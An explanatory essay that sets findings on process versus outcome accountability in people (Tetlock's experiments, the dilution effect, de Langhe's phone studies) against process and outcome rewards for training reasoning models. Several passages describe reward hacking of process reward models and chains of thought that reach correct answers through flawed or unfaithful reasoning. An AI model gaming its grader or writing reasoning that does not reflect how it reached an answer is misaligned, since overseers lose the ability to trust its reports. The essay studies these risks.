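# Process and Outcome Accountability, and What They Predict for Training Reasoning Models

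## Judging the method or judging the result

Accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgements to others and face consequences for doing so badly. Its two main forms are process accountability, in which evaluators judge how a person reached a decision regardless of the result, and outcome accountability, in which they judge only the result. Psychologists and management researchers have compared the two for decades. More recently, developers of language models have faced what looks like much the same choice. When they train a model to solve problems, they can reward the reasoning it writes down or only the final answer. If the resemblance is more than verbal, psychologists' findings about people may help predict how trained models turn out.

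### Accountability and its forms

*An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015), a review of the research, defines accountability as a state of mind. A person is accountable in this sense when she thinks that an audience that matters to her may evaluate her and may want an explanation, and that rewards or sanctions depend on the evaluation. The evaluation need never take place. Depending on what people know about the audience and whether they have already committed themselves, they may look for flaws in their own view, gather reasons for it, or adopt whatever view they think the audience favours.

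Suppose a doctor treats a patient with chest pain. Under process accountability, a reviewer reads the doctor's notes and checks whether she took a proper history, ordered the tests that the symptoms called for, and considered a second diagnosis before settling on the first. If so, the reviewer judges that she did well, even if the patient died. Under outcome accountability, the reviewer looks only at whether the patient recovered. Hybrid accountability puts some weight on both. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, observe that most real systems are hybrids whose weights shift from task to task.

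The debate between supporters of process accountability and supporters of outcome accountability can get heated, in fields as different as intelligence analysis and public schools. Supporters of process accountability say that a doctor controls her actions but not their results, so judging her on results rewards or punishes her for luck. Their opponents reply that people often find ways to control supposedly uncontrollable results once they are under pressure to improve them. They add that people judged on process come to follow rules by rote and cite best practice to excuse poor results.

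Medicine offers arguments for judging both the method and the result. According to *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001), results differ between doctors partly because their patients differ, and chance, nutrition and poverty also affect them. Measures of process detect differences in the quality of care more readily, but results can reflect things that are hard to measure directly, such as an operator's technical skill. An editorial, *Assessing the quality of care*, adds that a measure of process is useful only if research has shown that the process works.

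Even people who mean to judge the method find it hard to ignore the result. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told people about decisions and how they turned out, and found that the outcome affected how people rated the decision itself. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated part of this with 692 participants in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Participants read about a physician who went ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Some participants read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed, but the physician knew the same things in both versions. On a scale from −3 to 3, the decision was rated 1.81 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed.

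Outcomes can sway experts' judgment too. A summary on PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, describes a study in which experienced anaesthesiologists reviewed pairs of cases that differed only in how badly the patient was injured. They were about 30% more likely to call the care substandard when the injury was severe. So a hospital whose official policy is process accountability may still have a good deal of outcome accountability in practice.

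Process accountability also varies in how much the person knows about the standard. A doctor may have a written protocol to follow, or she may know only that someone will ask her to explain herself. Patil and colleagues point out that in most laboratory experiments, participants under process accountability did not know which procedures their evaluators thought good. Participants under outcome accountability often knew how their answers would be judged. This vagueness may explain some of process accountability's good results in the laboratory, since a person who cannot guess what the judge wants has to find reasoning that would satisfy almost anyone, while a person with a protocol can simply conform to it.

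### How a language model learns from a score

A language model is a program that produces text a small piece at a time, drawing each piece from probabilities it computes from the text so far. It usually does better on hard questions if it first writes out some reasoning, which researchers call its chain of thought. A training prompt printed in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) instructs the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, which lets a program pick out the answer and ignore the rest.

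Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. For a language model it goes roughly like this:

1. The model receives a problem and writes several attempts at it, each with a chain of thought and an answer. Because it draws its words by chance, the attempts differ.
2. A grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward. The grader can be a person, a program that compares the answer with a key, or another model.
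3. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the text of high-scoring attempts becomes more likely and the text of low-scoring attempts less likely.
4. The loop starts again with new problems.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had a model write 96 solutions to each school arithmetic problem. A program discarded the solutions with wrong final answers, and the researchers trained the model to imitate the rest.

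Everything then depends on what the grader looks at. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, and in its plainest form it is

R(outcome) = 1 if the final answer is correct, 0 if it is not.

Developers sometimes add a small reward for following the required format. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), a correct answer in the required format earned 1.0, a wrong answer in that format earned 0.1, and anything in the wrong format earned 0.

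A process reward depends on the quality of the reasoning steps. If the chain of thought has *n* steps and the grader gives step *t* a score *s*ₜ, the simplest formula, which Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, also uses, is a sum:

R(process) = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ.

Answer keys are easy to get, but few problems come with a key to every possible line of reasoning, so developers often train a second model on step-by-step judgements to score each step. This is called a process reward model. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used one to estimate the probability that each step was correct, then multiplied those probabilities to score the whole solution, so a single step that was probably wrong gave the whole solution a low score.

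A hybrid reward combines the outcome and process rewards, for instance as *w* × R(outcome) + (1 − *w*) × R(process), where *w* is the weight on the answer. R(process) is an average over steps, so that both rewards range from 0 to 1.

Researchers do not all use the term "outcome supervision" in the same way. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) applies it to a single score for the overall quality of a chain of thought. For a comparison with accountability, however, such a score belongs on the process side, because the grader has to examine the reasoning to produce it.

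### One problem, two solutions

A café buys 5 boxes of 12 eggs. Six eggs break and the cook uses 20. How many are left? The answer is 34. Suppose a model writes the two solutions below, and a grader gives each step 1 if it is correct as it stands and 0 if it is not.

| | Solution A | Score | Solution B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 5 × 12 = 62 | 0 | 5 × 12 = 60 | 1 |
| Step 2 | 62 − 6 = 54 | 0 | 60 − 6 = 54 | 1 |
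| Step 3 | 54 − 20 = 34 | 1 | 54 − 20 = 36 | 0 |
| Outcome reward | | 1 | | 0 |
| Process reward, as a sum | | 1 | | 2 |
| Process reward, as a product | | 0 | | 0 |

Solution A makes two mistakes that cancel, while Solution B is correct until the last subtraction. A gets the full outcome reward, so training makes all of its steps more likely, including the claim that 5 × 12 is 62. B gets no reward, so its two correct steps become less likely along with the wrong one. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly notes that training on outcomes may penalise the whole of a five-step solution that goes wrong at step three. Over many problems, these effects should partly average out, because calculating 5 × 12 as 62 will usually lead to a wrong answer. But this happens slowly, and only to the extent that wrong steps lead to wrong answers.

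If the process reward is the sum of the step scores, it ranks the solutions in the opposite order. That seems fair to the reasoning, but it favors the solution that gives the café the wrong number of eggs. A sum also rewards padding: adding the line "12 eggs make a dozen" to Solution B raises its score from 2 to 3 without improving the solution. This is one way to get the overlong chains of reasoning that *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) lists among the risks of process feedback. Multiplying the scores removes the reward for padding, because no step scores above 1 and so an extra step can't raise the product. But A and B then tie at zero, and the reward doesn't reflect the grader's knowledge that B was nearly right.

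Small scoring conventions also affect the scores. Uesato and colleagues counted every step after the first major mistake as incorrect. Under that rule, A's last step also loses its mark, so A scores 0 to B's 2.

Judging both the process and the answer still means preferring one kind of failure to the other for this pair of solutions. By the step scores in the table, A averages 1/3 on process and B averages 2/3. With equal weights on answer and process, A wins by 2/3 to 1/3. B wins only if the answer carries less than a quarter of the weight.

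How often real models produce something like Solution A depends a great deal on the model and on what counts as an error. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected solutions by three frontier models to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. Of the 154 solutions with the correct answer, 24, or roughly one in six, contained a reasoning error. Any false claim counted as an error, even if the answer didn't depend on it. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports higher rates for three much smaller models, with seven or eight billion parameters, whose correct answers came with flawed reasoning between 50% and 69% of the time. The gap is too large to ignore, but it isn't a clean measure of progress because the tasks and scoring rules differ.

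*GRACE* (2026) is a benchmark in which models reason from a supplied text. Of the chains of thought with at least one step unfaithful to the text, 49.5% still ended in the correct answer, so a grader who checked only the final answers would have passed about half of the flawed chains.

Training on outcomes alone can leave a model's reasoning unsound. In the logic experiment with rewards of 1.0, 0.1 and 0, correct answers rose from 46.0% to 91.31% while the soundness of the reasoning stayed low. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) goes further, warning that accuracy can improve at the expense of the reasoning.

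Process rewards are still not the obvious choice. An answer key is hard to exploit, but a process reward model is itself a trained model. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that such models can be biased and open to reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the developers wanted. If the grader in the egg problem had accepted 62, Solution A would have earned a mark for a false step as well as for a correct answer.

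### The analogy

The model's situation matches the doctor's fairly well. The grader corresponds to the reviewer, the chain of thought to the doctor's notes, and the reward to the hospital's praise or blame. *A Survey of Slow Thinking-based Reasoning LLMs* (2025) sorts the supervision of reasoning into process, outcome and hybrid, the same division that Patil and colleagues use for employees. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) already apply the language of accountability to what models write. They treat an AI system as a "proxy actor" whose stated reasons are its account to an audience, but they call this a methodological abstraction and do not claim that the system is a moral agent. Their purpose is auditing, and the bolder idea is that findings about accountable people predict what happens to a model when its developers start rewarding its reasoning.

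Developers want such a reward to produce deliberation, meaning reasoning that considers alternatives, catches mistakes and changes the answer when it should. But the grader scores only text. A doctor who decides on a hunch can write impeccable notes afterwards, and a reviewer who sees only the notes will praise her for them. Similarly, a grader can't tell from the text of a chain of thought how faithful it is, that is, how well it reflects what actually produced the answer. Rewarding good reasoning may therefore produce deliberation, or only text that looks like it.

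Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision "directly rewards an aligned chain-of-thought" instead of using results as a stand-in for it. That may be right, but they did not test it. They trained graders, and did not use reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. If genuine deliberation and a good imitation of it earn the same score, the reward alone does not lead training to favour genuine deliberation.

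The analogy is a hypothesis, and its weak spot is that accountability works on people through expectation. The doctor thinks differently because she expects a review. Training doesn't require the model to expect anything. The grader scores finished attempts, and the adjustment that follows changes which attempts the model tends to produce next. This selection might or might not give a model the same habits that expecting a review gives people. A finding about people supports a prediction about models only if its cause has some counterpart in training, and researchers have to establish that case by case, with experiments on models.

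## How people respond when they must justify themselves

People who expect to answer for a judgement sometimes think harder about it, but they may also just agree with whoever is asking or hold more firmly to their own view. In 1985 the psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed the social contingency model, a theory of when to expect each response. He assumed that everyone in social life has to answer for their conduct and, according to Psych Safety's summary of his paper in *Accountability*, that people generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) add in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* that people tend to be "cognitive misers", who prefer quick and easy ways of making up their minds.

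### Three situations

Suppose a university committee member must soon say whether student fees should go up, and expects to explain her view to a colleague.

If someone must justify her view to a colleague who she knows opposes higher fees, and she has not yet committed herself, she can simply oppose them too. This takes almost no thought and will probably be well received. Tetlock calls this strategy of adopting the audience's known view the acceptability heuristic. Negotiators seem to do something similar. When they expect to justify a deal to constituents who want them to be tough, they find it harder to compromise than negotiators without that pressure.

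If she doesn't know what her colleague thinks, she can't just adopt the colleague's view. An objection could come from either side, so she has to work out what a reasonable critic might say against raising fees and against leaving them unchanged. Tetlock uses the term "preemptive self-criticism" for looking for objections to a view before settling on it.

Someone who has already told a committee that fees should go up will spend most of her thought on reasons why she was right. Changing sides would make her look weak, and dwelling on the case against her position would make it harder to defend. Tetlock calls this response defensive bolstering, and it may partly explain why people in escalation experiments keep putting money into a failing choice.

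The wish to save effort explains why people conform when they can and think only when they must. It explains bolstering less well, because thinking up arguments takes work, and someone trying only to save effort would stop after one reason. The theory therefore also uses pride to explain bolstering. According to Tetlock and colleagues, people do not want to appear to lack the courage of their convictions. Saving effort may still play a part, since defending one position is easier than weighing several.

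People can also mix these strategies. Someone about to justify a view to a stranger might guess the stranger's opinion, shift their own view towards it, and think through the likely objections.

### The 1989 experiment

To test the theory, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned 325 people to eight groups. Everyone considered the same four policy issues: affirmative action quotas, tuition at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and capital punishment.

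All participants learned that everything they wrote would stay confidential and that researchers at another institution would analyse it. Some learned only this. The rest also learned that they would have to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Of these, some knew nothing about the other person's views, while others heard that he or she held consistently liberal or consistently conservative views.

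Half of the groups had five minutes to write down their thoughts on each issue before marking their stand on scales from unfair to fair, foolish to wise and bad to good. The other half took a stand first and wrote down their thoughts afterwards. Everyone knew about their audience before taking a stand.

Two coders then scored the written thoughts for integrative complexity on a scale from 1 to 7, and nobody scored 7. The score depends on how many distinct sides of an issue a person takes into account (differentiation) and how far the person connects them (integration). On capital punishment, one participant who scored 1 called the practice barbaric, cited the commandment against killing, and couldn't see why some people had such trouble understanding this. A participant who scored 3 had mixed feelings, because some crimes seemed to deserve death but the courts might execute someone innocent.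 A participant who scored 5 explained that people disagree because victims want revenge and criminals want leniency, so a lot depends on whose point of view one takes. On balance, this participant supported the death penalty, but only for especially vicious crimes and only when guilt was certain.

A high complexity score does not mean a good answer. The coders ignored which side a person took, and a simple answer can be right when a complex one is wrong. Questions like these also have no answer key.

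The table gives the average results. Attitudes also run from 1 to 7, and higher numbers are more liberal.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, stand first | Attitude, thoughts first | Attitude, stand first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Person with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

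Among people who wrote down their thoughts first, those who expected to face someone whose views they didn't know averaged 2.05, while those who expected to face nobody averaged 1.56. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is not large. Coders give a 2 when a person only hints at another side, for instance with a qualifier. So on average, people went from mostly ignoring the other side to hinting at it, a smaller change than the term "preemptive self-criticism" suggests.

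Tetlock and colleagues considered whether people facing a stranger had coped in an easier way, by giving middling answers that nobody could object to much. This group's attitudes averaged 4.68, only slightly closer to the midpoint of 4 than the 4.80 average of people who did not have to justify themselves to anyone.

When people took a stand before reporting their thoughts, expecting to talk with someone whose views they didn't know made their thinking more one-sided instead of more complex. Their complexity scores averaged 1.39, compared with 1.64 for those who expected no conversation. Taking a stand first also brought people's thoughts closer to their positions. The correlation between liberal attitudes and the number of liberal thoughts was 0.74 when the stand came first, up from 0.60 when the thoughts did.

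Taking a stand did not simplify people's thinking in private, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected it to because people like to feel consistent. Among people who faced nobody, the scores were 1.56 and 1.64 for the two orders of taking a stand and writing down thoughts, a difference well within chance. Taking a stand narrowed people's thinking only when they also expected to defend that stand to someone. It may still have had some effect in private, because people who faced nobody wrote down 2.26 liberal thoughts per issue after taking a stand, against 1.75 when the thoughts came first. Tetlock and colleagues did not test that comparison separately. Most participants leaned liberal, so they seem to have added support for their own side without losing sight of the other.

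Another surprising result is that people moved towards their audience's views only if they had written down their thoughts before taking a stand. Their averages were 5.49 for a liberal audience and 4.37 for a conservative one, while the averages hardly differed among people who took a stand first. If people conform to save effort, those who had to take a stand at once should have conformed at least as much. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that participants had tried to see the issues as their future partner would and had worked some of that perspective into their own view. Conformity therefore took some thought, at least in this experiment, and "heuristic" may be the wrong word for it.

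Personality mattered less than expected. Dogmatic people were no more likely than others to bolster their views, and socially anxious people were no more likely to conform. Accountable participants reported feeling more nervous and uncomfortable than the rest, but also having more fun.

The participants leaned liberal, which makes the complexity scores harder to interpret. They wrote down 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones, and the conservative thoughts often qualified a liberal argument, which raised the score. A high score therefore partly reflected whether a liberal participant had included conservative points. This may partly explain why people who expected to meet a conservative scored 1.76, slightly higher than those who expected to meet a liberal.

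### When accountability improves thinking

The 1989 experiment varied only what people knew about their audience and when they took a stand. Ten years later, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed a much larger body of research and identified more conditions. They concluded that accountability is most likely to make people think carefully and self-critically if they learn of it before they commit themselves and don't know the audience's views. The audience should also care about accuracy, be more interested in how people reach a judgement than in any particular result, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

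Most of these conditions rule out an easier way to satisfy the audience. People cannot copy views they don't know, and they have nothing to defend if they have not yet taken a position. An explanation that only sounds good will not satisfy listeners who know the subject and want the truth. If the audience only wants a certain result, people can aim for that result and skip the thinking.

People who feel that an audience is illegitimate and has no business influencing them may assert their own views more vigorously or stop trying, according to a passage of the review quoted in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017). In that interview, Tetlock adds that people need to respect the audience.

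These conditions are hard to meet all at once. A hospital that gives its doctors a written protocol, for example, has made its views known. The same would go for a grader with a fixed scoring rule, if a grader counts as an audience at all. Even politicians, who answer to millions of strangers, can learn their audience's views because, as Tetlock points out to Beck, they spend a good deal of time with pollsters.

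Tetlock told Beck that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." A chapter on intelligence analysis from the US National Academies also calls accountability "no panacea" and recommends controlled field trials before agencies rely on it.

*Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (2025) found that neither process nor outcome accountability significantly reduced people's tendency to let their own interests influence their judgements of other people's moral character. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which the effect of accountability on performance ratings varied greatly, depending for instance on whether raters answered to a superior or to the person they were rating. A single null result does not refute Lerner and Tetlock's list, which only describes when accountability is most likely to help, but it is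 a reason not to assume that telling people they will have to explain themselves is enough to improve their judgement.

### Changed thinking or changed talk

Lerner and Tetlock also asked whether accountability changes how people think or only what they are willing to say. If it changes only what they say, the result is like a doctor writing impeccable notes on a decision she made on a hunch.

Accountability clearly changes some of what people say without changing what they think. Tetlock described to Beck what he calls elastic-band shifts, in which people move towards an audience's view and snap back once the audience has gone. Some of the shift in the 1989 experiment may have been of this kind. When Tetlock and colleagues adjusted for the thoughts people had written down, the shift towards a known audience shrank but did not disappear. Changes in people's thinking seem to explain part of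 the shift, and politeness may explain the rest.

The complexity scores are better evidence that thinking changed. The experimenters promised everyone that their written thoughts would stay confidential, and told those expecting to meet someone that this person would see only their answers on the scales, so nobody had an obvious reason to show off in the written thoughts. But someone who expects a conversation may rehearse it while writing, and a list of talking points can look much like a list of considerations.

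In an earlier experiment by Tetlock, people read the evidence from a murder trial. Normally, first impressions affect how people interpret what comes later. Accountability removed this bias, but, as Psych Safety reports, only when people knew before reading the evidence that they would have to justify themselves. If accountability only made people more careful about what they said, a warning after the evidence should have worked as well, so it seems to have changed how they took the evidence in.

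A 1987 experiment by Tetlock and Jae Il Kim supports the same conclusion. Participants predicted how other people had answered a personality test, and those held accountable made more accurate predictions and had more realistic confidence in them. People can become less overconfident just by toning down what they say, but that is less likely to explain the better predictions.

It is much harder to tell how people respond to pressure to justify themselves outside the laboratory. Tetlock once studied whether American presidents' statements become more complex immediately after they take office, before they could have learned much about the job. He told Beck that coders contrast qualifiers such as "however" and "although" with amplifiers such as "moreover". But a speechwriter can add a "however" even if the president hasn't weighed anything. Tetlock said that researchers in the laboratory can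 specify whether a person is conforming, bolstering or criticising her own view. In politics these are harder to tell apart, and rivals have every reason to describe self-criticism as flip-flopping and bolstering as principle.

### When more thought does harm

Accountability can worsen people's judgement even when it makes them think more. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, showed this with the dilution effect, in which people make weaker predictions from a useful piece of evidence when they are also given irrelevant facts.

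Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grade average of a student called Robert. Some learned only how many hours a week Robert studied, either 3 or 31. Others also learned irrelevant facts, for example that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, that he called himself cheerful, and that he had never dated anyone for longer than two months. At least 80% of the people in a pretest had thought these facts useless for predicting grades. Other groups got additional relevant facts that either supported or contradicted what the study hours suggested.

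Before they saw any evidence, half of the participants were told that researchers would interview them on tape about the kinds of information people use to form impressions of others. The other half were told that their answers would be confidential. Everyone was free to ignore the evidence, and anyone who found it useless was supposed to predict the average, about 3.0. The table shows how far the predictions were from 3.0.

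| What participants knew about Robert | Not accountable | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.575 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant facts | 0.315 | 0.11 |
| Study hours and contradictory facts | 0.175 | 0.075 |
| Study hours and supporting facts | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The irrelevant facts moved everyone's predictions towards the average, but they moved accountable people's predictions about twice as far, by 0.51 of a grade point against 0.26. Accountable people treated Robert's cheerfulness and tennis playing almost as if they were evidence against what his study hours suggested. The results were similar when the same participants judged how likely it was that a psychotherapy patient was a child abuser. On an 11-point scale, irrelevant facts such as a skiing injury and an IQ of 110 moved accountable people's judgements from 2.55 points away from the midpoint to 0.45, while the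 other participants' judgements moved only from 2.35 to 1.45.

Here too, accountability seems to have changed how people used the evidence, rather than simply making them cautious. When they knew only the study hours, accountable people were no more moderate in their predictions than the others. When they had supporting facts, they made more extreme predictions. Simple caution would have produced moderate predictions in both cases, because a moderate prediction is easier to defend in an interview than an extreme one.

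Participants often read meaning into the irrelevant facts about Robert. One took his short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would be bad for his grades. Another decided that a cheerful person must be superficial. A third reasoned that someone who plays sports has plenty of energy and so should do well. In the groups given irrelevant facts, accountable people's impressions of Robert averaged 2.10 for integrative complexity, compared with 1.50 for the others. People with more complex impressions tended to make less extreme predictions. When Tetlock and Boettger adjusted for complexity, the extra dilution under accountability shrank but did not vanish, so complexity may be only part of the explanation.

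This result suggests that Lerner and Tetlock's conditions don't guarantee good judgement. The study came close to meeting them. Participants knew before they saw any evidence that they would have to explain themselves, they didn't know what the interviewers thought of Robert, and the interviewers were researchers who wanted to know how people used information. Accountable participants did think in more elaborate ways, but they were no better at telling which facts mattered. Tetlock and Boettger concluded that whether complex thinking helps depends on the task. It can keep people from judging too quickly on a first impression, but it can also lead them to look for patterns in noise.

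Their experiment has a weakness, which they discuss. In ordinary conversation people don't mention irrelevant things, so a participant could reasonably assume that the experimenters had a purpose in mentioning Robert's tennis. An interview about the kinds of information people use might well have strengthened that impression. If so, accountable people were being cooperative rather than careless. Robert did not exist, so there is no true grade average to show whose estimate was closer.

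In *The dilution effect*, Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017) tried to reduce the experimenter's role in this effect, but did not make participants accountable. They analysed the answers of 185 people who read about a killing in Paris and rated how likely it was that the defendant had assaulted the victim. The participants then read that he had threatened the victim several times, and half also read that he took long strides and liked bright clothes. When the information came from named witnesses, the threats alone raised belief in his guilt by about 7 points out of 100, while the threats and irrelevant remarks together lowered it by about 1 point.

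Madsen and colleagues take this as evidence that the dilution effect does not come from the rules of conversation, but the evidence is weak. The witness who made the irrelevant remarks was unreliable, so readers may have reacted to her rather than to what she said. In another version without named witnesses, both groups ended at almost the same level of belief, about 70 and 69, and the apparent dilution comes from their different starting points. In a second study, the reliable witness made the irrelevant remarks and the dilution disappeared. But the unreliable witness now reported the threats, which no longer made the defendant seem guiltier, so the irrelevant remarks had no effect to dilute.

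The conversational explanation may well account for some of what happened with Robert, but people have less of that excuse in ordinary work. A patient's chart contains many facts that nobody chose for their relevance to the diagnosis, and a doctor who expects to defend her decision has a reason to treat every one as significant.

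## Why judging the process helps on some tasks and not on others

Most of Tetlock's experiments compared people who had to justify themselves with people who did not. When psychologists compared process accountability directly with outcome accountability, people judged on process nearly always did better. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga argued that this advantage depends on the task. They suggested that earlier researchers had tested only the kind of task on which process accountability helps.

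### Early evidence for judging the process

In 1996 the psychologists Siegel-Jacobs and Yates asked people for probability judgements. Some expected to be evaluated on how they reached their judgements, and others on how accurate the judgements were. De Langhe's thesis *Contingencies*, which includes the 2011 article, reports that people judged on process were more consistent and better calibrated. Someone is well calibrated if, of the things she calls 70% likely, about 70% happen. In another experiment the gain was in discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that turn out true than to things that turn out false. Researchers disagree about whether the judgements were also more accurate overall.

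People judged on process also used irrelevant information more often, much as accountable people did when they predicted Robert's grades. But they don't seem to have looked up more information. Sluga's thesis, *Hour of Judgment*, reports that Siegel-Jacobs and Yates tracked what information people consulted and found no difference between the groups.

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suspected that stress explained the difference. People have less control over results than over methods, so being judged on results is more worrying, and worry can impair thinking. Nobody tested this for twenty years, until Häusser and colleagues measured stress in an experiment on inventing product ideas. They found similar levels under both kinds of accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates also thought that process accountability might give people some guidance. Sluga finds this implausible because the instructions in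 most experiments are so vague.

There is better evidence that process accountability makes people pay attention. In 2002 Brtek and Motowidlo asked people to judge managers' leadership potential from an interview, and those held accountable for their process were more accurate. They also scored higher for attentiveness, based on how closely they followed the interview, how alert their posture was, whether they took notes and how thoughtful they were afterwards. Attentiveness statistically accounted for the gain in accuracy, but the experimenters did not vary it separately, so it may partly reflect something else, such as interest in the task.

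Judging people on results may also do harm. In 1986 Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to guess from three of a student's grades whether the student had graduated with honours. Everyone learned that a simple rule, guessing "honours" if at least two of the grades were As, would be right 70% of the time. People whose evaluation and pay depended on accuracy departed from the rule more often than the others, and did worse as a result. De Langhe suggests they may have been looking for a better rule.

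### Weighing features or remembering cases

De Langhe and colleagues distinguish two ways that people make predictions. They can work out how much each feature matters and add up the effects, which is called cue abstraction, or they can recall similar cases and expect a similar result, which is called exemplar memory. For example, a manager using cue abstraction might expect a phone to sell moderately well because it has a long battery life but awkward software. A colleague using exemplar memory might expect the same because a similar phone sold moderately well last spring.

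To see when each method works, suppose a farmer grades the water and soil of each plot as either 1 (poor) or 5 (good) and wants to predict the harvest in sacks. The harvest is the sum of the two grades in one region and their product in another.

| Water | Soil | Harvest (sum) | By weighing | By recall | Harvest (product) | By weighing | By recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.4 | 1 | −3 | 1.4 |
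| 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 5 | 9 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 5 | 9 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 9.6 | 25 | 21 | 23.1 |

The predictions by weighing come from the best rule that adds a fixed number of sacks for good water and a fixed number for good soil. Where the grades add, the rule starts at 2 sacks, adds 4 for each good grade, and predicts every harvest exactly. Where they multiply, the best rule starts at −3 and adds 12 for each good grade. It is wrong by 4 sacks on every plot and predicts a negative harvest on the worst one. This is because good water adds 4 sacks on poor soil but 20 on good soil, and the rule has to use their average, 12, for both.

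To predict by recall, a farmer remembers all four plots and takes a weighted average of their harvests, counting a plot one-twentieth as much for each grade that differs from the plot in question. The predictions are slightly off in both regions because the average includes the other plots. But the farmer doesn't need to know how water and soil combine, so recall works about as well for products as for sums, at least when similar plots have similar harvests.

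De Langhe and colleagues call tasks like the first region's elemental and tasks like the second's configural. They predicted that process accountability would strengthen weighing but not affect recall, so it would help only on elemental tasks, where the features' effects add up. Someone who expects an interview about her strategy has a reason to find rules she can state. Recall may be more automatic, so the extra effort may not improve it.

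De Langhe and colleagues were less sure about how process accountability affects recall than how it affects weighing. It could help with recall too, if storing and retrieving cases takes effort, but it could also interfere. They cite experiments by Timothy Wilson and others in which people who analysed their reasons for liking something afterwards agreed less with experts and relied less on their original impressions.

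A farmer could notice that he should multiply the grades, and he could easily explain this to an interviewer. The theory therefore depends on people adding when they weigh things up. Students making quick predictions may well add out of habit, but people reasoning explicitly can also multiply.

### The phone experiments

In the first of three experiments, 131 students predicted how popular simple mobile phones would be with elderly customers. The eight phones differed in colour, shape and number of buttons, and each appeared fifteen times. After every prediction, the students saw the phone's "actual" popularity, so they could learn. Some knew from the start that an interviewer would ask how they made their predictions and that only the quality of their justification would count. The rest knew that only their accuracy would count.

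For half of the students, the features added up:

popularity = 1 + 3*a* + 2*b* + *c* + a random error,

where *a*, *b* and *c* are each 1 or 0 depending on the phone's features. For the other half, the researchers took the same total without its error, *s*, and transformed it:

popularity = 7 − ⅔(*s* − 4)² + a random error.

Phones with a middling total of 4 were now the most popular, and those with the lowest and highest totals were the least popular. This relationship is a curve rather than a product, but weighing the features separately works even less well here than in the farmer's second region. Averaged over the other features, blue phones are exactly as popular as red ones, and shape and buttons make no difference either. The best additive rule therefore gives 4.67 for every phone.

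Students judged on process reported thinking more systematically on both tasks than students judged on results, averaging 3.82 against 3.54 on a five-point scale. As the theory predicted, they made more accurate predictions only on the task where the features combined additively.

A second experiment with 87 students showed the same pattern. On the additive task, the average error was 2.46 points on a 0-to-10 scale for students judged on process and 2.73 for students judged on results. Process accountability helped students who had scored lower on a test of abstract reasoning. For students with high scores, the kind of accountability made no difference.

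In the third experiment, 86 students did only an additive task, this time with four features, and the errors were 1.38 and 1.71. The researchers fitted a mathematical model of weighing and one of recall to each student's predictions, then checked how well each model predicted the same student's answers for unseen phones. Among students who described themselves as less inclined to analytical thinking, the weighing model fitted better for those judged on process than for those judged on outcome. The recall model fitted about equally well under both kinds of accountability. Process accountability thus seems to have led less analytical students to weigh the features, as the others already did.

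The evidence that process accountability doesn't affect recall is weaker. The third experiment had no configural task, so the researchers never modelled how people solved one. In the first two experiments, students hardly learned the configural task. Someone who ignored the phones and always answered 4.67 would have had an average error of 2.33 in the first experiment, or somewhat more with the random error included. The students' average was 2.35. In the second experiment, the same strategy gives 3.43, and the students' average was 3.41. They improved only a little with practice. Perhaps both groups recalled past phones equally well, as the theory predicts, or perhaps the task was too hard to reveal a difference between them.

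All three experiments also lacked a group with no accountability, so we can't tell whether judging the process improved predictions on the additive task or judging the results made them worse.

### Weaker results in later experiments

Sluga repeated the additive experiment with student volunteers from the same university's pool, using materials that de Langhe had reviewed. People judged on process again did better, but the difference was about half as large as in the original experiment, and uncertain enough that there may have been no real difference. The process group knew a little more about which features mattered and may have taken slightly longer over each prediction. Sluga also asked participants how confident they were in their predictions and, unlike Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, found no sign that process accountability improved calibration.

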